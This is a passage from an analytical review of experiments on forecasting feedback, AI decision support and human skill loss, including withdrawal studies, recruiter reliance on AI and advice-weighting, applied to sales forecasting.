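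Performance feedback can fail when it doesn't tell people what to do. Remus, O'Connor and Griggs (1996), in *Does Feedback Improve the Accuracy of Recurrent Judgmental Forecasts?*, studied repeated forecasts of series whose underlying pattern changes over time. According to Legerstee and Franses, performance feedback was no better than outcome feedback. They report that information about the properties of the series helped, but that adding information about the forecasters' own thinking gave no further benefit. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues had found the same for probability forecasts in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*.

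The performance feedback in that experiment was only a mean absolute percentage error. A planner who is told that her forecasts are off by 20% on average doesn't know whether to raise or lower them. Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes (2016), in *Using a rolling training approach to improve judgmental extrapolations*, compared this kind of feedback with feedback on bias. They asked 105 engineering students in a forecasting course to extend graphs of quarterly data by a year. For half of the series, students first forecast three earlier years and saw their errors after each one. Some saw signed errors, which showed whether each forecast was too high or too low, and others saw only the size of the errors.

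This training reduced the error of the final forecasts by a median of 3.8% across series. The reduction was 4.9% for students who saw signed errors and 3.9% for those who saw only the sizes of their errors, but the 3.9% reduction was not statistically significant. Students practised on the same series that they later forecast, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with those series. The rolling feedback also took time that a planner with hundreds of products would not have.

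Information about the task is generally the most effective kind of feedback in these experiments. Sanders (1997), in *The impact of task properties feedback on time series judgmental forecasting tasks*, gave 98 people information about the pattern and noise in eight artificial series, and their accuracy improved. Legerstee and Franses also count a statistical model's forecast as information about the task, though they note that it arguably isn't feedback, because people see it before they make their own forecasts. This category therefore includes automated support, and better accuracy while the model's forecast is on the screen is only assisted performance.

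### Telling people about their own bias

Software could also analyse the forecaster's errors and leave the forecasting to her. Balla and Setzer, in *Debiasing judgmental decisions by providing individual error pattern feedback* (2026), designed a system that stores a forecaster's past judgements alongside the true values. It uses a set of rules to compare this record with a library of biases and the error patterns they typically produce. If her forecasts regularly exceed the outcomes, for example, the system reports the pattern, names overestimation as the likely bias and may add an explanation. She then decides whether and how to use this feedback in her next forecasts.

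Balla and Setzer prefer this to correcting forecasts automatically because that can make good judgements worse. In earlier work on company cash-flow forecasts, Blanc and Setzer found that automatic correction improved accuracy overall, but that the largest corrections produced both the greatest improvements and the greatest declines.

The version that Balla and Setzer tested was much simpler than the full design. It computed one statistic, the mean percentage error:

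MPE = (100/n) × Σ (estimate − true value) / true value

A person whose estimates are on average 50% above the truth has an MPE of 50. To remove a bias of that size, she would multiply her next estimate by two-thirds.

In the first experiment, 97 students used a map to help them estimate the populations of countries, the lengths of rivers and the heights of mountains. For each question they also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. After 15 questions, 51 students saw their MPE, the correct answers and whether each range had contained the answer. The other 46 saw a blank page. Everyone then answered 15 new questions. In the second experiment, 61 students estimated distances between cities, calories in foods and heights of buildings.

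| Share of students who | First: feedback | First: none | Second: feedback | Second: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved their MPE in the right direction | 82% | 54% | 91% | 62% |
| Moved it most in the category where they had been least accurate | 63% | 44% | 72% | 48% |
| Reduced their average absolute error | 65% | 52% | 75% | 45% |

Feedback clearly changed the direction of people's errors, but the evidence that it made people more accurate is weaker, since the gain in accuracy was statistically significant only in the second experiment. The published p-values also match one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction. With a two-sided test, the evidence that students adjusted most where they needed to would fall short of the usual 5% threshold in the first experiment as well as the second.

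About a fifth of the students who received feedback in the first experiment moved their bias in the right direction without becoming more accurate. Balla and Setzer think most of them overcorrected. Feedback also led overconfident students to widen their ranges in the first experiment (68% did, against 34% without feedback), but the second experiment did not replicate this result.

Balla and Setzer also compared the students with automatic correction. For each student who received no feedback, they calculated the MPE of the first 15 answers and divided each later answer by 1 + MPE/100. This reduced the error of only 26% of students in the first experiment. However, one extreme answer can distort this correction. If a student overestimates one population tenfold and gets the other 14 answers exactly right, her MPE is 900/15 = 60, and the correction makes each accurate later answer 37.5% too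 low. Correcting each category separately helped 50% of students, so people's advantage over a better correction method may be small.

It's also unclear how much the bias statistic contributed. The students who received feedback saw the right answers as well as their MPE, while the others saw neither. One student reported doubling the measured length of rivers because rivers are not straight. This was a useful lesson about the task, but the student could have learned it from the answers alone. A third group that saw the answers without the MPE would have separated the two effects. The experiment also tested students immediately and measured how many improved rather than how much they improved, so it provides little evidence about lasting skill.

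### Learning from monthly sales forecasts

Forecasters can develop sound judgement from experience if the signals they see have a stable relation to the outcome and they get enough prompt, clear feedback to learn that relation. Weather forecasting comes close to meeting these conditions. Goodwin and colleagues note that researchers have partly attributed the almost perfect calibration of US weather forecasters to regular, prompt feedback.

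Monthly sales forecasts may meet the first condition. If a statistical model predicts wins better than the base rate does, the signals contain something to learn. The second condition is harder to meet. The outcome of a large deal comes too late for forecasters to learn much from it. Asking whether the deal will close this month gives a quicker answer but a less clear one, because the month's record shows "not closed" both for a customer who signs five weeks late and for one who never buys.

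She can also draw the wrong lesson from deals she neglects, even when no model has told her to drop them. Suppose she has 20 equally promising deals, each with a 40% chance of closing if she gives it normal attention. She likes ten of them, rates those at 60%, works hard on them and wins six. She rates the other ten at 20%, neglects them and wins two. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score of 0.20 beats the 0.24 she would get by rating every deal at the overall win rate of 40%. She therefore appears able to tell good deals from bad ones, although her forecasts came true only because she acted on them. The forecasts are useful to a finance director who wants to know next quarter's revenue, but they reinforce the seller's mistaken belief that the neglected customers deserved less of her time.

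People do poorly with outcome feedback even in simulated tasks where their actions affect later results. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, participants managing simulated software projects performed best with cognitive feedback and poorly with outcome feedback alone.

If a seller working alone stops improving early for these reasons, she has less to lose from an automated score than the delegation model implies, compared with carrying on as before. The fairer comparison may be with a seller who gets good feedback on her own forecasts, but few firms seem to keep the records needed for it. Niu and Harvey observe that companies often discard sales forecasts after using them for planning, which makes even a simple calibration report impossible.

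It is uncertain how much such reports would help professionals, because most of the evidence comes from short experiments. *Developing expert political judgment*, a study of forecasting tournaments, criticises earlier research for relying on students who had little reason to master the task and on training sessions that often lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Experienced sellers might learn more because they care about the result, or less because their habits are long-standing.

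A firm that wants to try this has to choose how many forecasts to summarise. Ten deals are too few, but three years of deals may describe habits that the seller has already dropped. Balla and Setzer suggest asking experts for extra estimates that the business doesn't need, to build a usable record. In sales, a seller could forecast colleagues' deals. She would get more outcomes each month, and her own effort would not affect the added ones.

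## Experiments that supply automated predictions and then remove them

A forecaster who gets good feedback on her own forecasts can at least correct her biases. Researchers can test whether a model's predictions help or hinder this learning by showing them to some people for a while and then removing them. In the experiment closest to forecasting, people who had used a model made slightly worse decisions without it than people who had never had it, but the difference may be due to chance. Experiments with arithmetic and reading found clearer effects in the same direction, but they tested people only minutes after removing the help.

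### What a withdrawal test compares

A withdrawal test has to compare people who have lost the tool with people who never had it, because the users' own earlier results would be a misleading baseline. Losing good advice lowers accuracy whatever people have learned, so users who get 72% of decisions right with a good model and 62% without it may still have learned as much as anyone working alone.

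In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, the comparison after removal measures the skilling effect, and the comparison while one group still has the tool measures the global effect. To split the global effect into its immediate and habituation parts, researchers need a third group that works alone at first and gets the tool later.

A tool's advantage can shrink because its users become careless or because people without it improve, which leaves the tool less to add. Only carelessness is a habituation effect. If people who have just received the tool do better with it than people who have had it all along, long use has probably made people worse at using it.

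Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that measures all four effects. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. For twelve monthly sales forecasts, this takes 24 schedules (always, never, 11 starting months and 11 stopping months), so a firm would need at least 24 sellers, and many more for precise estimates. The design also assumes that the model stays the same throughout and that a seller's decisions don't depend on whether her colleagues have the tool. The second assumption could fail on a real sales team, because someone who has lost the score can ask a colleague for it.

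The experiments that researchers have actually run are simpler. They remove the tool once, for everybody at the same point.

### A hidden rule in a simulated market

Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, recruited 291 people in Great Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person made 60 investment decisions, one in each of five rounds in 12 simulated markets. They chose between a bond that paid 2 units either way and a stock that paid 4 units if the market was high and nothing if it was low. The right choice therefore always earned 2 units (4 euro cents) more than the wrong one.

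Before choosing, each participant saw the opinions of four fictitious experts, each predicting a high or low market. The experts' accuracy followed a fixed rule that depended on the economy. The first expert was right 80% of the time in a good economy and 50% in a bad one, and the second was right 50% and 80% of the time. The third was right 38% of the time in a good economy and 65% in a bad one, and the fourth 65% and 38%. Participants knew that a stable pattern existed and that working it out would pay, but not what it was. They saw the true market state after every round, and learned after every fifth round whether the economy had been good or bad.

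For the first 30 decisions, 149 of the participants also saw the prediction of a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. Bauer and colleagues told them that the model was right more than 85% of the time. The other 142 saw only the experts. The predictions then disappeared without warning, and everyone made another 30 decisions under the same rule.

| Correct choices | Decisions 1–30 | Decisions 31–60 |
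|---|---|---|
| Had the model for the first 30 | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Difference (percentage points) | +11.5 | −3.2 |

People who used the model still learned something. Those working alone improved from 56% correct in the first market to 66% in the seventh. Those who had used the model scored 61% in the seventh market, their first without it. If they would also have scored 56% alone at the start, they learned about half as much from their first 30 decisions as people without the model. This is slower learning rather than deskilling, because nobody had the skill to begin with.

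The advantage of people using the model over people working alone also shrank, from 13 points in the first market to 10 in the sixth. Both groups became more accurate, but the people working alone improved faster. But with only two groups, Bauer and colleagues could not measure how much long use had changed the way people treated the predictions.

Regressions on the first 30 decisions suggest that people came to trust the model more without understanding it better. The rate at which they overruled it fell by 1.6 percentage points per market. *The Dependency Dilemma* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, also estimates that the share of wrong predictions that people overruled fell by about 2 points per market (p = 0.052).

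People in this task would have done better to accept every prediction, which would have made about 85% of their choices correct instead of 72%. The published averages imply that people overruled the model in about 21 of every 100 decisions, and that the model was right in about 17 of those cases. They overruled roughly 26% of its wrong predictions and 20% of its right ones, so they could barely tell the wrong predictions from the right ones.

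### How reliable the difference is

Bauer and colleagues report that the 3.2-point difference after removal is statistically significant at the 1% level in a chi-squared test. The test appears to treat all 8,730 decisions made after removal as independent, because doing so with the published percentages gives the same result. But each person made 30 of these decisions, and someone who has worked out the rule will do well on most of them, so the decisions are not independent.

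A standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between people. With 30 decisions per person and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The standard error of the difference then rises from 1.0 to 1.6 points, which puts the result close to the usual 5% threshold. A ρ of 0.05 would mean that people's true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 11 points, which seems plausible for a puzzle that some people solve and others don't. If people varied more, the result would no longer be significant. The 11.5-point gain with the model would remain significant under a much larger correction.

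Bauer and colleagues also estimated the gap separately for each market, where repeated decisions by the same person matter less because each person made only five per market. The former users were 5 and 6 points behind in the first two markets after removal and between 1 and 4 points behind in the last four. Only the 6-point gap was significant at the 5% level. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the former users caught up. They may have, but the standard error for the last market is 2.6 points, so a remaining gap of 5 points would also fit the data.

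The experts' published accuracy rates also cannot account for the model's performance. The model was right in about 85% of the decisions that participants saw, but under those rates, someone who saw only the four opinions, as the model did, could be right at most about 66% of the time. In either economy, one of the first two experts is right 80% of the time and the other only guesses, so they agree half the time, and when they agree they are right 80% of the time. When they disagree, the other two experts add little, and the best possible guess is right about 51% of the time. Even someone who also knew the state of the economy could reach only 82%. The experiment must therefore have differed in some way from its published description.

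This makes it hard to say how much there was to learn. The people who never had the model reached 65% accuracy. If the published rates are correct, they had learned almost everything they could from the opinions in a single round. If the opinions could support 85% accuracy, these people had missed most of the rule, and a longer experiment might have shown a larger gap between the groups.

### Seeing the model make a mistake early

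The model's first prediction was wrong for 12.1% of its users. Because this happened by chance, comparing them with the other users is a fair test of whether an early mistake matters.

People who saw the early mistake overruled 25.9% of later predictions, compared with 20.4% for the others. They did slightly worse while they had the model (69.2% correct compared with 72.1%, not a significant difference) and better after losing it (65.4% compared with 61.4%). Their accuracy after removal was almost the same as that of people who had never had the model. Bauer and colleagues conclude that "blind" trust held back learning, and suggest that firms make sure employees know a model can be wrong.

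The evidence for this is thin, because 12.1% of 149 is only 18 people. The 4-point difference after removal has a p-value of just under 0.08 even if every decision counts as independent. With the correction above and a ρ of 0.05, it would be about 0.24. The idea is still reasonable, since people who believe a tool is always right have little reason to check it.

Firms could change how people use the advice, for example by asking them to give their own answer before they see it, instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake.

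### Weighing the gain against the loss

If we take the estimates at face value, the model added 11.5 points to the accuracy of each assisted decision and took 3.2 points from each unaided one. About 3.6 unaided decisions (11.5/3.2) would therefore cancel the gain from one assisted decision, so a team would be worse off with the model only if it made more than 78% of its decisions after losing access.

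In the experiment, one group had the model for 30 of their 60 decisions, and another group never had it. The first group made about three and a half more correct choices than the second over the 30 decisions with the model, and about one fewer over the 30 without it. Over all 60 decisions, the first group was right 66.8% of the time and the second 62.7%.

On these numbers, a sales team that lost its scoring software for one month a year would still be about 10 points more accurate over the year than a team without the software. It would gain 11.5 points in each of the other 11 months and lose 3.2 points in the month without it. The risk of an occasional outage is therefore a weak reason to avoid a good model.

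The calculation assumes that the loss stays constant, but it may change. The gap seemed to narrow as the former users practised, which would make the model's net benefit larger than calculated. But people might fall further behind if they used a model for longer. In this experiment, people working alone stopped improving after about 20 decisions, so the model's users had little room to fall further behind. In a job where people keep learning for years, the loss could be much larger. If it grew to 10 points, the loss over little more than one unaided decision would cancel the gain from an assisted one.

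A firm is likely to lose its model, or stop trusting it, when the market changes suddenly, and mistakes may also cost more at those times. If a mistake made without the model costs four times as much as one made with it, the 3.2-point loss on each unaided decision counts as 4 × 3.2 = 12.8 points, which is more than the gain on an assisted one.

Bauer and colleagues worry about lost skill partly because a model can go wrong while people are still using it. But their experiment removes the predictions completely, so participants know the model is gone. It doesn't measure how long people would keep following a model that had stopped working without warning.

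### Paying for hints in logic puzzles

Bauer and colleagues showed participants a prediction whether they wanted it or not. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people had to ask for help and pay for it, so the researchers could see how much of the work participants did before asking.

The participants put six objects in order by following five logical rules, and earned a point for each puzzle they solved. They worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which two groups could ask a simulated assistant for help and a third could not, and then alone again. The assistant was always right. Each request revealed the position of one object and lowered the participant's score by 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The researchers analysed data from 124 people, all with at least an undergraduate degree.

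Most people improved a lot with practice. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects each person placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people with no help, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help.

The researchers assigned the prices at random, so the comparison is fair, and the groups came out in the order one would expect if help reduced learning. But the difference between cheap help and no help was significant only at the 10% level, and only in a one-sided test. In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those who had never had help.

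The researchers also fitted one formula to everybody, predicting each person's speed in the last phase, without help, from her speed in the middle phase, when help was available. People who had asked for help were 0.22 correct placements per minute slower than predicted, and people who had not asked were 0.15 faster. So if two people were equally fast in the middle phase, the one who had used help would later be slower by 0.37 placements per minute, about a tenth of the average speed. A manager who ranked her team by assisted performance would therefore overrate the people who relied on the tool.

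However, people chose whether to ask for help. Of the 82 who could ask, 33 never did, and they may have been people who would have learned quickly anyway. People who spent a larger share of the middle phase working alone before asking improved more, after adjusting for initial ability. Each extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The number of requests made no difference after the same adjustment. These results fit the idea that trying a problem first protects learning, but people who enjoy puzzles may both try longer and improve more.

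Learners who can request AI help whenever they want may practise less, even when they know that it harms their learning, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

### Giving up sooner

People may do worse without a tool because they have learned less or no longer try as hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure both in three trials with 1,222 people in the United States.

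In the first trial, people solved 15 fraction problems. One group could consult OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar during the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could get the correct answer by typing only a word or two. The sidebar disappeared without warning for the last three problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers did not reduce their pay, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The third trial replaced fractions with reading comprehension.

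| Results after removal | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial almost certainly exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But people with the AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 6 of the 191 people with AI and 43 of the 163 without it, so the group without AI lost far more of its weakest members.

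Liu and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the trial, this time basing exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took without help. The two groups then lost similar shares of people (11.7% and 12.9%). They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of solutions its members had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups were interrupted in the same way. The difference in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6. The smaller difference was still statistically significant and is the better estimate for fractions.

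In all three trials, skipped problems made up about half of the shortfall, and wrong answers made up the rest. In the second trial, people who had used AI solved 6 percentage points fewer of the problems and skipped 3 points more. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the other two trials but not in this one (p = 0.24). Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes ordinary effort feel slower and harder.

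People probably didn't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. They may have been less willing to work, or missed the practice that the other group got from solving harder problems and seeing the solutions whenever they made mistakes. Either effect could fade quickly. Liu and colleagues tested people only on the three problems immediately after removing the assistance, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

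After the second trial, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. About 61% had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who reported not using it solved 89%.

The random assignment shows only that offering people the AI lowered the average score by 6 points. It does not show that asking for answers does harm or that asking for hints is safe, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did much better than the group that never had access to it (89% against 77%), and they cannot have learned fractions from an AI they did not use. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, although the pretest, which had only three easy problems, did not show a significant difference. The people who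 asked for answers may likewise have been weaker to begin with.

AI help may have similar effects on programming, where people need to understand a system as well as get an answer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help weakened people's understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Some ways of using the help kept people mentally engaged and preserved their learning. Liu and colleagues list this study among those with small samples, so its results are tentative.

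### Recruits, veterans and short experiments

These results apply most directly to new recruits. Much like Bauer and colleagues' participants, a recruit who sees an algorithmic score from her first week has a rule to learn and a model that makes learning it less urgent. She may well learn more slowly than she would without it.

But how much skill a recruit loses by using the score depends on how fast she would have learned without it. In the experiments, participants who worked alone saw the result of each decision immediately and improved by about 10 points within half an hour. A seller's results come slowly and are hard to learn from, so a recruit may lose less skill in her first months than the experiments suggest, although the loss could build up over a career.

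The experiments provide much less evidence about experienced professionals. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who were 26 years old on average and doing a simple puzzle, may not represent highly skilled professionals. They suggest testing people who already have the relevant skill, then use a model and lose access to it. The fraction trials come closest to this, since most adults learned fractions at school. Their results suggest that an experienced forecaster who suddenly loses her software might at first put less effort into working without it. She would have better reasons to persist than the participants, who earned nothing extra for correct answers, because she could lose a customer. Observational studies of endoscopists before and after they started working with AI bear more directly on whether years of using a score would also erode her judgement, though they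 lack random assignment.

These tasks also differ from forecasting in that none of them needed anything only the person knew. The assistant in the logic puzzles was always right, the AI in the fraction trials already had the solutions, and the market model made far better use of the four opinions than the participants did. A seller, by contrast, may know that a customer's finance director has just resigned, while the model knows only that the customer has stopped answering emails. If she accepts the model's score without thinking, she loses practice and also makes the forecast worse while the model is still available. The gains from help in these experiments are therefore probably larger than an experienced seller would get.

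*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that, in randomised experiments, AI help reliably improves people's performance while they are using it, but its effects on what they can do alone range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results seem to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. However, no study in the review randomly assigned who did the thinking, and the review treats this explanation as strong but unproven.

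Some evidence links AI use to better unaided performance among very skilled people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study looked for signs of it in practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer rapid corrections. Among people who joined after AI tools became common and later reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards this pattern performed better without AI.

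Yao's explanation is a selection effect, in which people who used AI to support their practice became good enough to qualify for the contest and people who used it instead of practising did not. If he is right, studying only established professionals would make automated help look safer than it is, because the people it harmed would already have dropped out. But programmers who are getting better also solve problems at the first attempt, so some people whose records suggest AI use may not have used it.

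## Experiments on passive and active use of automated forecasts

In the withdrawal experiments, people mostly chose how much to rely on the help, so it is hard to say whether blind trust held back their learning. Experiments that vary the tool or the task suggest that people accept some wrong forecasts without checking them and overrule many right ones. Telling people what information the model already uses seems to help more than giving them extra ways to change its forecast. Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy with the tool, so they provide little evidence about unaided skill.

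### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied 181 professional recruiters to test whether a more accurate tool makes people less careful. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew who deserved an interview.

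One group of recruiters worked alone. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. All the recruiters first judged four applications alone and then eight with whatever help their group had, learning after each one whether they were right. The main results come from the next 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback.

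Recruiters with the 75% AI followed it less often than those with the 85% AI, and they spent longer on each application than any other group. They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Dell'Acqua concludes that a good but imperfect AI led recruiters to stop paying attention, and that a firm may sometimes get better decisions by giving its staff a less accurate one.

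The share of correct decisions gives this much weaker support. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) estimated from the regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. Each group made about 1,300 decisions, so the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points even if every decision were independent.

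Recruiters also can't have simply accepted what they saw, because following the 85% AI blindly would have made them right 85% of the time. To score 74%, they must have overruled at least 11 of every 100 recommendations, and more if any of their changes were correct. Bauer and colleagues' participants did much the same in the simulated market, where they rejected right predictions almost as often as wrong ones. The better AI may really have reduced recruiters' effort, but they would have made better decisions by accepting all its recommendations.

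Collins adds that recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the weaker AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have responded to this wording as much as to the accuracy figures.

Dell'Acqua did not test recruiters without the AI after they had used it, so the experiment does not show that AI erodes skill, despite its reputation for doing so. Recruiters with AI also did better on average than those without it. The results don't support the claims in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins, that recruiters with the better AI became "less skilled in their own judgment" and did worse than recruiters with no AI. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, but accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the 32 applications.

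### When a better tool should lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua also has a mathematical model of the problem, and it shows how much depends on the quality of people's checks. The AI gives each applicant a signal s between 0 and 1. If half of all applicants are good, the probability that this one is good comes to

s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

where a is the AI's precision. At a = 1 the signal is worthless. An AI that always backs the likelier answer is right with probability 1 − 0.5^a, which is 75% at a = 2 and 85% at about a = 2.74.

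The recruiter can follow the AI or check the application herself. Checking always reveals the truth and costs C, a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to her, so she checks only when the AI's probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she follows the AI when it gives its answer a 95% probability and checks the application when it gives 85%. A more precise AI gives probabilities near 0 or 1 more often, so she checks less and lets more of its mistakes through.

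The following figures apply the model to two AIs as accurate as the ones in the experiment.

| Cost of checking | AI's accuracy alone | Applications checked | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 40% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 20% | 92.9% |

When checking takes little effort, the better AI makes decisions worse, but by little more than half a percentage point even if checks never fail. When checking takes a lot of effort, the better AI leads to better decisions, because people would have followed either AI most of the time. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. By paying closer attention, such a recruiter can improve on an AI that is right 85% of the time only if she can tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

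Experienced people may be better at handling poor AI advice. About 72% of the recruiters said they had considerable experience in recruitment. They did better than their less experienced colleagues with the 75% AI, but worse with the 85% and perfect AIs. Dell'Acqua explains that they were more willing to think for themselves, which helped only when the advice was poor. This would mean that a veteran seller adds most to a mediocre scoring model and may worsen the results of an excellent one. The evidence is weak, though, because the analysis included only about 45 less experienced recruiters, roughly 11 in each of the four groups, and people with more experience may differ from the rest in other ways.

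### Averaging one's own view with the model's

People who overrule good advice don't necessarily dislike algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute people's weak response to confident AI predictions mainly to overconfidence in their own information, and less to doubts about the AI. If that holds for sellers, the calibration reports that reduce overconfidence might also help them use a model better.

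A forecaster often does have a good reason to depart from the model, because she knows something it doesn't. The difficulty is using that knowledge in the right cases and in the right amount. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people take a shortcut, which they call naïve advice weighting. A person makes her own forecast, compares it with the algorithm's and settles on a point between them:

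final forecast = model's forecast + w × (own forecast − model's forecast)

The weight w stays the same whether or not the forecaster has useful information. This is a problem because the gap between her forecast and the model's comes from both her private information and her mistakes in handling information the model already uses. A constant weight takes the same share of both.

Suppose a model predicts weekly demand of 100 cases for a product, which is correct in ordinary weeks. The planner tends to guess 110 because she remembers the good weeks. One week in ten, a customer runs a promotion that the model doesn't account for, and demand rises by 40 cases. The planner knows about the promotion and guesses 150.

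| Method | Ordinary week (demand 100) | Promotion week (demand 140) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Planner alone | 110 | 150 | 10 |
| Halfway between | 105 | 125 | 6 |
| Model, plus 40 for a promotion | 100 | 140 | 0 |

In this example, giving the planner's forecast any constant weight above zero does worse than using the model alone, even though she knows something valuable. She changes the forecast too much in the nine ordinary weeks and too little in the one week when she should change it.

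Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. People did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, and this bias raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and this reduced error by 25%. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

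Software could copy this quite easily. A scoring tool might list the factors it uses, such as deal size, deal age and the number of recent emails, then ask the seller what else she knows and how much it matters. She would lower the score if she knew that the customer's finance director had resigned, but not if she only had a bad feeling about the unanswered emails, which the model has already counted.

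Private information also mattered in radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the context of each case did.

All of this concerns performance with the model's help, and the effect on unaided skill could easily be the opposite. A planner who asks only what the model has missed gets good practice at spotting promotions but none at forecasting an ordinary week, and without the model she would still guess 110.

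### Explanations and outcome feedback

A common way to discourage passive acceptance is to have the software explain its forecast. Evidence suggests explanations may help only when people also find out whether the forecast was right.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had gathered for a 2024 review. Every study compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI, in tasks from classifying images to predicting house prices. Two members of Berger's team independently coded each of the 370 results for features that might help people learn, such as practice trials and outcome feedback. Only ten of the studies gave outcome feedback.

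The outcome measure is synergy, the performance of people and AI together minus that of whichever did better alone, in standard deviations.

| Results included | Number of results | Estimated synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
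| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Only the estimate for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. Among results with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (interval 0 to 0.94). Among results without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues think that people can use an AI's explanations well only if feedback lets them learn how reliable the AI is. Suppose the software gives a deal an 80% chance of closing because the customer has a budget and came to three meetings. These reasons sound sensible even if the model is poor. If the seller sees that only half of such deals close, she learns to discount those reasons and can better judge the next explanation. If she never sees the outcomes, a plausible reason may just make her more willing to accept the score.

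This explanation is reasonable, but the data can't establish it because no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally. The analysis compares studies that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The 24 results that combine explanations with feedback come from only five studies, one of which accounts for three of the tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the original review's study characteristics added in turn, and the direction of the results held. This is somewhat reassuring, but the repeated analyses can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

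The synergy measure also penalises studies whose AI is much better than their participants. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had strongly negative synergy with the 85% AI and synergy close to zero with the 75% AI, although both groups made about the same share of correct decisions. If the studies without feedback happened to use such AI, they would show worse synergy regardless of the explanations' effect.

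In this analysis, people mostly learned when to rely on the AI. In three studies with detailed records, people agreed more with a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals. That improves their performance with the AI but does not necessarily improve their unaided skill.

Sellers would also get much poorer feedback than these participants did. Almost all the results with feedback come from experiments that gave it after every trial, and every experiment took place in an artificial setting. Berger and colleagues expect late or noisy feedback to hinder learning. A firm that adds explanations to its scoring software but doesn't report how past scores turned out may therefore create the conditions associated with the worst results.

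### Showing the parts of a sales forecast

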